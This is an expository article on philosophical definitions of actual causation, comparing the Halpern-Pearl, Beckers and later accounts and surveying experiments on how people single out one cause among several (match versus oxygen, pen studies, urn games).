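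The two definitions give different results for a case in which a gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder. All the members obey and shoot at once, and any one shot would have been enough to kill. Under the 2015 version, the leader's action is a cause, because without it nobody would have fired. A member's shot is not part of a cause, because changing the leader's action alone would have prevented the death. The philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. Under Beckers's definition, each shot is a cause, because firing it guarantees the death and not firing it would not.

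Beckers also goes back to the example of Luke, Dan and Anna. In each row below, Luke loads Dan's gun and Anna shoots the prisoner. The prisoner dies if Anna shoots or if Dan shoots a loaded gun.

| How the two shots are related | Does Dan shoot? | Is Luke's loading a cause, or part of one? (2015 version) | On Beckers's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | yes | yes | yes |
| Dan shoots only if Anna does | yes | no | yes |
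| Anna shoots only if Dan does | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent | no | no | no |
| Dan shoots only if Anna does not | no | no | no |
| Anna shoots only if Dan does not | no | yes | no |

On Beckers's definition, Luke's loading matters exactly when Dan used the gun. The 2015 version does not follow this pattern. Its worst result is in the last row, where Anna shot because Dan held fire. If Luke had left the gun empty and Dan had pulled the trigger, Anna would have held fire and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so the 2015 version counts Luke's loading and Dan's holding fire together as a cause, although nobody fired the gun that Luke loaded.

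Beckers's other example is less successful. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay at the campfire or go on a round-up. If voters 1 and 2 agree, they get their way. If voters 2 to 5 all agree and voter 1 disagrees with them, voter 1 gets her way. Otherwise the majority wins. Voters 1 and 2 choose the round-up and the other three choose the campfire, so the round-up wins. Under the 2015 version, each of the three votes for the campfire is part of a cause of the round-up. For example, if voters 2 and 3 had both switched, the campfire would have won by three votes to two, though neither switch alone would have changed the result. Halpern agrees that this is wrong and would correct it by adding variables.

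On Beckers's definition, voter 3's vote for the campfire is also a cause of the round-up, although Beckers claims that only the votes of voters 1 and 2 are. The votes of voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 guarantee the round-up whatever voter 2 does, because the rules favour voter 1 both when voter 2 agrees with voter 1 and when all the others oppose voter 1. If voter 3 had chosen the round-up instead, the four votes would not have guaranteed it, since voter 2 could have given the campfire a majority.

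### The choice of variables

A defender of the 2015 version could answer the gang objection by changing the model, which treats the leader's order and his shot as one variable. We could instead use separate variables, with the order leading to his shot and to each member's shot. No single shot is then a but-for cause, but the victim would have survived if nobody had fired. All the shots together are therefore a cause, and each is part of it. The order is also a cause, because without it nobody would have fired.

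Adding a variable can also make a correct verdict wrong. In one of Hitchcock's examples, Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy jumps up and blocks it, so the window stays whole. With variables only for the throw, the block and the window, Suzy's throw is not a cause of the window's staying whole. If we add a variable for the rock's being in the air, her throw counts as a cause. This is because, if we hold fixed that the rock is flying and suppose that Suzy did not throw it, Billy does not jump and the window breaks. Halpern and Pearl responded in 2005 by letting modelers exclude combinations such as a flying rock that nobody threw.

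The verdict in the train example also depends on the choice of variables. If one variable records which track the train takes, then sending it down the right-hand track does not cause its arrival under either the 2015 version or Beckers's definition. If the model has a separate variable for each track, both definitions count it as a cause. When we hold fixed that no train is on the left-hand track and suppose that the engineer did not flip the switch, the train is on neither track and never arrives.

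*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) proposes a definition that does not count such switches as causes. When we test a candidate cause, we may change only variables that it does not affect. The switch affects both tracks, so we may not suppose that either is empty, and the train arrives whichever way the switch is set. Suzy's throw does not affect whether Billy throws, so we may suppose that he doesn't, and then the shattering depends on her throw. The definition also requires that every step between cause and effect be a cause too, which excludes Billy's throw. Finally, it requires that the alternative to the cause would not have been a cause of the same effect.

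This works for the usual rock-throwing story. But suppose that Billy waits and throws only if Suzy does not. A simple model needs two equations:

- Billy throws if and only if Suzy does not.
- The bottle shatters if and only if Suzy or Billy throws.

The same equations describe the railway if we read "Suzy throws" as "the train takes the right-hand track" and "Billy throws" as "the train takes the left-hand track". Yet most people think that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and that the engineer's choice of track did not cause the train to arrive. Any definition that uses only these equations must get one of the cases wrong. Lee and Bareinboim accept this and hold that a modeller must add intermediate variables to distinguish the cases. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a definition of actual cause needs more than the equations, and suggest adding information about what is normal.

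Once we have chosen the variables of a causal model, the world determines which equations are correct, and we can in principle check them by experiment. But no choice of variables is uniquely right, and different reasonable models may give different causes for the same event. When asked about a serious car accident, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up.

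The choice of model still has to be defended. If a lawyer blames faulty brakes, for example, the other side can attack the lawyer's model for leaving something out. The choice also matters in engineering. Caltais and colleagues found that two fault trees can fail under exactly the same combinations of failures and still give different causes, except under the 2015 version of the definition, which depends only on the combinations. They consider sensitivity to the tree's structure an advantage of the earlier versions, because the intermediate steps in a fault tree stand for real subsystems that an engineer can repair.

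### Causation without causal models

Halpern and Pass restate the 2015 version without causal models. On their definition, A is a cause of B if both are true, no part of A is superfluous, and there is some other truth C such that B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. This requires only a theory of counterfactuals, such as Lewis's possible-worlds account. When all the statements only list the values of variables in a causal model, the definition gives the same results as the 2015 version.

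This definition lets A and B be statements that the equations of an ordinary model cannot easily express. For example, A can be an either-or statement or a statement about what someone believes. The definition also allows reasoning backwards from a change to its causes, as in "if the sprinkler had been off, the season would have been rainy", which Pearl's interventions rule out. *Counterfactual Spaces* goes further and defines counterfactual probabilities without using interventions. It treats how much the actual and imagined worlds have in common as a separate choice, whereas Pearl's models fix this in advance.

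This extra freedom brings back an old problem. Strevens showed that on Mackie's account, adding an either-or statement can make a sneeze a cause of the sultan's death. Here, let C be "either the eunuch sneezed or the sultan did not die", which is true because the eunuch sneezed. If he had not sneezed and C had still been true, the sultan would not have died, so the sneeze counts as a cause of the death. Halpern and Pass define causation relative to a language, and C must be a statement in that language. The example shows that the language must exclude some either-or statements, so some of what used to depend on the choice of variables now depends on the choice of language.

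Andreas and Günther (2022) start from sufficiency instead of dependence. They remove from the model the information about whether the effect occurred, and require that the effect then follow from the cause. They report that this definition handles overdetermination, preemption and switches.

### Chance and degrees

The Halpern-Pearl definitions assume that the equations and the background variables determine the values of all the other variables. Fenton-Glynn (2016) extended the definitions to probabilistic causes, and in 2025 Beckers generalised his counterfactual NESS definition to models in which the same conditions can have different results. According to Lee and Bareinboim, Beckers's generalised definition still classifies switches as causes.

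Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. In their example, a bank checks men's credit and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her because she is a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, and measures such as the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) assign them comparable responsibility.

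The 2015 version gives the right answer. Alice did not in fact fail a credit check, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that she was a man, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. Changing her credit makes no difference as long as she is a woman. Condition 2 requires only that such a dependence appear when some set of variables is held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues compute a score by averaging over many such sets and many alternatives to the cause, with weights the investigator chooses. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

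With the weights, an investigator can distinguish causes that the 2015 version treats alike. Someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. Someone else drops one 200 feet away, where it grazes a passing squirrel, which panics and carries the flame to the petrol station. Both matches are actual causes, but the second started a fire only by a fluke, and the investigator can give such circumstances little weight. However, the method needs a complete probabilistic model. It also estimates the average from random samples, so it can miss a dependence that appears only with a rare set.

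### One definition or several

Philosophers have tested most of these definitions by comparing their results with what people say about short stories. Beckers complains that there are "too many examples and even more intuitions" for this method to settle anything. In one standard example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!", and a corporal who always obeys the higher rank charges. Most writers say that only the major's order caused the charge. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the sergeant's order is also a cause, because the corporal would have followed it if the major had said nothing. Halpern and Pearl accepted this result. Under the 2015 version, only the major's order is a cause.

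Beckers instead begins with a principle and derives candidate definitions from it. This is an improvement because it explains why a definition has the form it does, and it revealed the link between the 2015 version and the NESS test. But the principle left six candidates, and he still had to use examples to choose among them. He used mostly Halpern and Pearl's examples and judgements, to avoid relying on his own.

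Hitchcock concludes that none of Pearl's definitions, nor any that followed, perfectly matches people's judgements. He compares the search to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates refutes one definition of justice after another. He finds this less troubling for actual causation than it first appears, because we can use the rock-throwing model to predict the effect of any intervention without deciding which throw was the actual cause. So actual causation may be partly subjective and have no exact definition, while the underlying causal structure remains objective. Halpern and Pearl also concede in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) that it is hard to argue that any definition is the right one.

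If there are several legitimate concepts of cause, different purposes may call for different definitions. The 2015 version is the most useful for preventing the next gang murder, because it picks out the leader, and stopping him stops everyone. A jury deciding whom to convict needs a definition that includes every member who fired. Even the odd verdict about Luke has a use, since a rescuer could have saved the prisoner by emptying Dan's gun and persuading him to fire it. But that verdict doesn't help a detective who wants to know how the prisoner died, because nobody fired Dan's gun.

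## Why the match and not the oxygen is called the cause

Someone strikes a match in a house and a fire breaks out. The fire would not have started without the match, or without the oxygen in the air, so both pass the but-for test. Both also belong to the same sufficient cluster and are actual causes under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Yet people say that the match caused the fire, and hardly anyone mentions the oxygen.

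Chemistry does not explain why we call the match the cause and not the oxygen. Pearl points out that fire is oxidation, so a chemist could call the oxygen the active agent and the match just a source of heat. Mackie's causal field, the background we take for granted, would include the oxygen. But Mackie thought that what we put in the field is largely arbitrary, yet nearly everyone makes the same choice here.

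### Abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré held that people pick out an abnormal condition or a deliberate human act as the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock report their observation that it makes sense to blame the oxygen only if there is some reason to think its presence abnormal. Houses contain oxygen whether or not they burn, so the oxygen does not explain why this house burned and others did not.

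When several people contribute to a harm, one person's intent can affect whether another's act is called a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss an example in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he wanted to start a fire, although the fire needed the petrol just as much in both cases.

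### Pearl's answer

Pearl explains the choice of the match over the oxygen by the probability of sufficiency (PS), the probability that a factor would produce the effect in a case where both the factor and the effect are absent. Suppose the house contains oxygen 99% of the time, someone strikes a match 1% of the time, and the two are independent.

- **Match:** Start from a case with no match and no fire. Striking a match starts a fire if there is oxygen, so PS = 0.99.
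- **Oxygen:** Start from a case with no oxygen and no fire. Adding oxygen starts a fire only if someone has struck a match, so PS = 0.01.

The probability of necessity (PN) is 1 for both, so it cannot explain the choice.

Pearl's 2019 note on this example conditions only on there being no fire, while the definition conditions on there being no struck match and no fire. If two fair coins decide whether there is oxygen and whether someone strikes a match, the note's version gives 1/3 and the definition gives 1/2. Three equally likely cases have no fire, and only one of them has oxygen. Excluding the case where the match is struck leaves two, one of which has oxygen.

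PS gives the right answer for the house, but it depends only on how often things happen, so it would be the same whether Bob was careless or malicious. It also does not distinguish the match from the oxygen when the two always occur together. If a single coin toss decides both, neither ever occurs without the other, so PS is zero for each.

### Ranking causes by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock use a broader idea of what is normal. It covers what usually happens, but also what morality, the law or an institution's policy requires, and how things like hearts and engines should work. They rank whole situations by how normal they are, and allow that some pairs of situations may not be comparable.

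Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, we show that an effect depended on a cause by considering an alternative in which neither occurs. Halpern and Hitchcock also require this alternative to be at least as normal as what actually happened, and they rank causes by how normal their most normal alternative is.

| Imagined alternative | What it shows | In a house | In a laboratory chamber normally kept free of oxygen |
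|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen but no match | The fire depended on the match | At least as normal as what happened | At least as normal as what happened |
| Match but no oxygen | The fire depended on the oxygen | Less normal than what happened | About as normal as the alternative without the match |

The oxygen is therefore a cause in the chamber but not in the house. A simpler method is to leave oxygen out of the model. Halpern suggests including it only where it might matter, as in a study of fires on Mount Everest. But then whoever chooses the variables has already decided whether oxygen can count as a cause.

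The ranking also fits the law's treatment of Anne and Bob. Suppose Anne's negligence is more abnormal than Bob's carelessness but less abnormal than his malice. When Bob is careless, removing Anne's negligence gives the more normal alternative, so she ranks higher as a cause. When he is malicious, he ranks higher. Both still count as causes, whereas the law does not treat Anne as a cause in the second case.

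A cause can also rank lower because its effect depended on many unusual circumstances. In another of their examples, a match sets fire to rum on a ship, the ship burns, the insurer loses a fortune, and a mentally unstable executive at the insurer kills himself. The suicide depended on the match only because there was rum nearby, something else to burn, and an insurance policy. The suicide depended on the financial loss whether or not any of these were present, so the loss ranks higher.

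This flexibility is also a weakness, because we can get a prediction from Halpern and Hitchcock's theory only if we first settle what is normal. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested that even in the laboratory we might blame the match, because striking it is a change and the oxygen is a standing condition. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that we could then treat the starting state as normal. Their theory can therefore fit either judgement.

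### The missing pens

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested the effect of rules with a story about a university department. The receptionist lets administrative assistants take pens from her desk but asks professors to buy their own. Both groups take her pens. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message.

Each participant rated one of two statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The statement that the professor caused the problem averaged 2.2, and the statement that the assistant did averaged −1.2. When other researchers repeated the study with a scale from 1 to 7, the professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When they changed the story so that professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor scored 3.0 and the assistant 3.53.

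*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a variant of the pen case that separates rules from frequency. Professors always take pens although the rules forbid it, and assistants never do although the rules allow it. Participants still tended to blame the professor. The probability of sufficiency (PS) gives the opposite answer, because an assistant taking a pen would almost always cause the problem, while a professor taking one almost never would.

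### Combining necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues proposed a formula for how strongly people regard C as a cause of E. They suggest that people imagine other ways things could have gone. When people imagine C absent, they check whether E would still have occurred with everything else as it was (necessity). When they imagine C present, they check whether E would occur even if other conditions varied (sufficiency). The strength of C is

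P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

P(C) stands for how readily people imagine C, which depends on how common it is and on whether it breaks a rule.

Suppose C and one other factor, A, both occurred. If the effect needs both, C has necessity 1 and sufficiency P(A), so its strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). If either is enough, C has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1, so its strength is P(C). The results for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are as follows.

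| | Rare event (0.1) | Common event (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| The effect needs both | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

For the house fire, the formula gives nearly 1 for the match and 0.02 for the oxygen. The bottom row contains a surprising prediction, that people should regard an abnormal event as less of a cause when either event alone is enough.

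Icard and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 480 online workers in the United States. After excluding those who misunderstood the story, they had 426 participants in the first and 370 in the second. Each participant read one story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that one of two events caused the outcome. In one story, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. The versions differ in whether the detector needs one person or two to go off, and in whether Billy has permission to be there. The second experiment varied how likely the event was.

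| Event that participants rated | The effect needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Followed the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

Abnormal events scored higher when the effect needed both events and lower when either was enough. The drop was less than one point in both experiments, but its size did not differ significantly between stories.

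Some psychologists hold that people call someone a cause because they blame them. This might explain why people rate Billy as more of a cause when he breaks a rule and the detector needs two people, but it is hard to see why blame would lower his rating when the detector needs only one. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking does not explain the drop either. When one person is enough, the alternative that shows dependence is an empty room, and if Billy had no permission to be there, an empty room becomes more normal compared with what happened. PS also fails to explain the drop, because Billy's entry is certain to set off this detector whether or not he has permission.

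The formula therefore does better than its rivals here, but the experiments did not test whether people imagine alternatives the way it assumes.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, argue that people judge causes by imagining many ways things could have gone, favouring those that are likely and close to what happened. On this account, people regard C as a cause of E to the extent that the two are correlated across these alternatives, without working out necessity and sufficiency separately. If nothing confounds C and E, and C never prevents E, this correlation equals the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) multiplied by the ratio of C's standard deviation to E's.

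If two events have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and alternatives are imagined at those rates, an effect that needs both events has a correlation of 0.94 with the rare one and 0.10 with the common one. If either event is enough, the two values swap. The two theories therefore rank the events in the same order, and only a more complicated case can distinguish between the theories.

Quillien and Lucas used a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls and wins, so no single ball was necessary. In this case, Icard's formula gives the likely balls a higher score than the unlikely ones. But a player usually gets the two likely balls anyway, so winning depends mostly on the unlikely ones. Drawing an unlikely ball raises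 the chance of winning from 8% to 83%, while drawing a likely one raises it from 1% to 17%. The 37 participants rated the unlikely balls higher as causes, with an average of 6.45 on a scale from 1 to 9, against 5.35 for the likely ones.

In another version, the player needs two coloured balls from three urns, where 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls are coloured. When the player drew coloured balls from all three, 191 participants rated the 50% ball highest, at 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the 5% ball and 5.12 for the 95% ball. The 95% urn usually yields a coloured ball and the 5% urn usually does not, so the result usually depends on the 50% urn. Icard's formula wrongly predicted that the 95% ball would be rated highest. When the player drew a black ball from the 95% urn and won with the other two, 197 other participants rated the 5% ball above the 50% ball, 7.65 to 6.36. The urns were the same,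 so the balls actually drawn must have affected the ratings.

Neither theory matched the ratings better in every game. In a third game, with 545 participants, Icard's formula matched the five average ratings better, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.80 for the other theory, but the two fitted the individual ratings about equally well.

People's judgements can also depend on something that played no part in the event. In the last study, 357 participants watched clips of a pinball-like game in which a top flipper sent the ball to one of two lower flippers, which knocked it into a bucket. They gave the top flipper an average rating of 7.11 when the other lower flipper would have missed the bucket, and 4.95 when it would have got the ball in. The ball never touched the other lower flipper and took the same route in both cases. Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *A counterfactual simulation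 model of causal judgment*, likewise found that people judged pairs of physical events very differently when the events were identical except in what would have happened otherwise. These results conflict with Hall's principle of Intrinsicness, at least as a description of how people judge, because the process was the same each time.

In all these cases, the researchers told or showed participants simple rules. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, tried a harder case. They taught 47 students that in mice, hormone A usually causes hormone B, and that B and C can each cause D. Each student made 56 judgements, some about which hormones were responsible for D in a particular mouse. The model that ignored the particular mouse fitted worst, so most students were reasoning about what would have happened in that mouse. For about 70% of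 the students, the best-fitting model was either Quillien and Lucas's or a new one in which people consider only a limited number of alternatives. No model predicted the full range of judgements. All the models measured causal strength by correlation, so the study does not test that measure against Icard's formula.

### What a cause is, and which cause people mention

These ratings might show what a cause is, or only which of several causes people choose to mention. Quillien and Lucas take the second view. They distinguish judging whether something influenced an outcome, as the oxygen did and the colour of the trees did not, from judging which influence was most important, and their theory is about the second judgement.

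We can test this by changing something that cannot affect how the outcome came about. In the pen story, the receptionist runs out because a professor and an assistant each took a pen, and she would have had one if either had not. The department's rules do not change this. But when the researchers let professors take pens too, the assistant's score rose from 2.51 to 3.53. The assistant did the same thing and had permission in both versions, so the score must reflect something other than how the pens ran out.

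David Lewis attributed the singling out of one cause to "principles of invidious discrimination" that he did not try to explain. Halpern and Hitchcock agree with Lewis that the causal structure is objective, but they think the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective and directs attention to what we should correct or whom we should hold responsible. They describe their disagreement with Lewis as being about whether actual causation belongs with the objective structure or with the selection.

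Their main argument for including normality in the definition is that cases with the same equations can require different verdicts, as Suzy's throw and the railway switch did. Suppose that an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The man survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a dropped match. The match counts as a cause of the forest fire, but few people would say that the antidote saved the man.

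However, Halpern and Hitchcock concede that another solution may be better. We can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. It did not, and if we hold that fact fixed, the man's survival depends only on the assassin's decision. This rules out the antidote as a cause without appealing to what is normal.

*Following the FAD* compares three theories, including Halpern and Hitchcock's, with ordinary judgements about variations on a simple story, and finds that none of the three matches them. It draws on the view that such judgements are about responsibility. If a definition of cause has to match ordinary judgements, adding normality has not been enough; otherwise, the experiments give little reason to add it.

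The distinction between causes and background conditions is less clear for omissions. A homeowner's flowers die in hot weather while she is away, and they would have lived if any of her neighbours had watered them. Some philosophers count every neighbour's failure as a cause, some count none, and some count only the failure of a neighbour who had promised to help. They all agree that watering would have saved the flowers, so no experiment on flowers could settle the dispute. Evidence about how people use the word "cause" is relevant, because the dispute may be partly about that word.

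The experiments explain why people call the match the cause, but they give no reason to deny that the oxygen was also a cause. Some archives prevent fires by keeping oxygen levels low in their storerooms.
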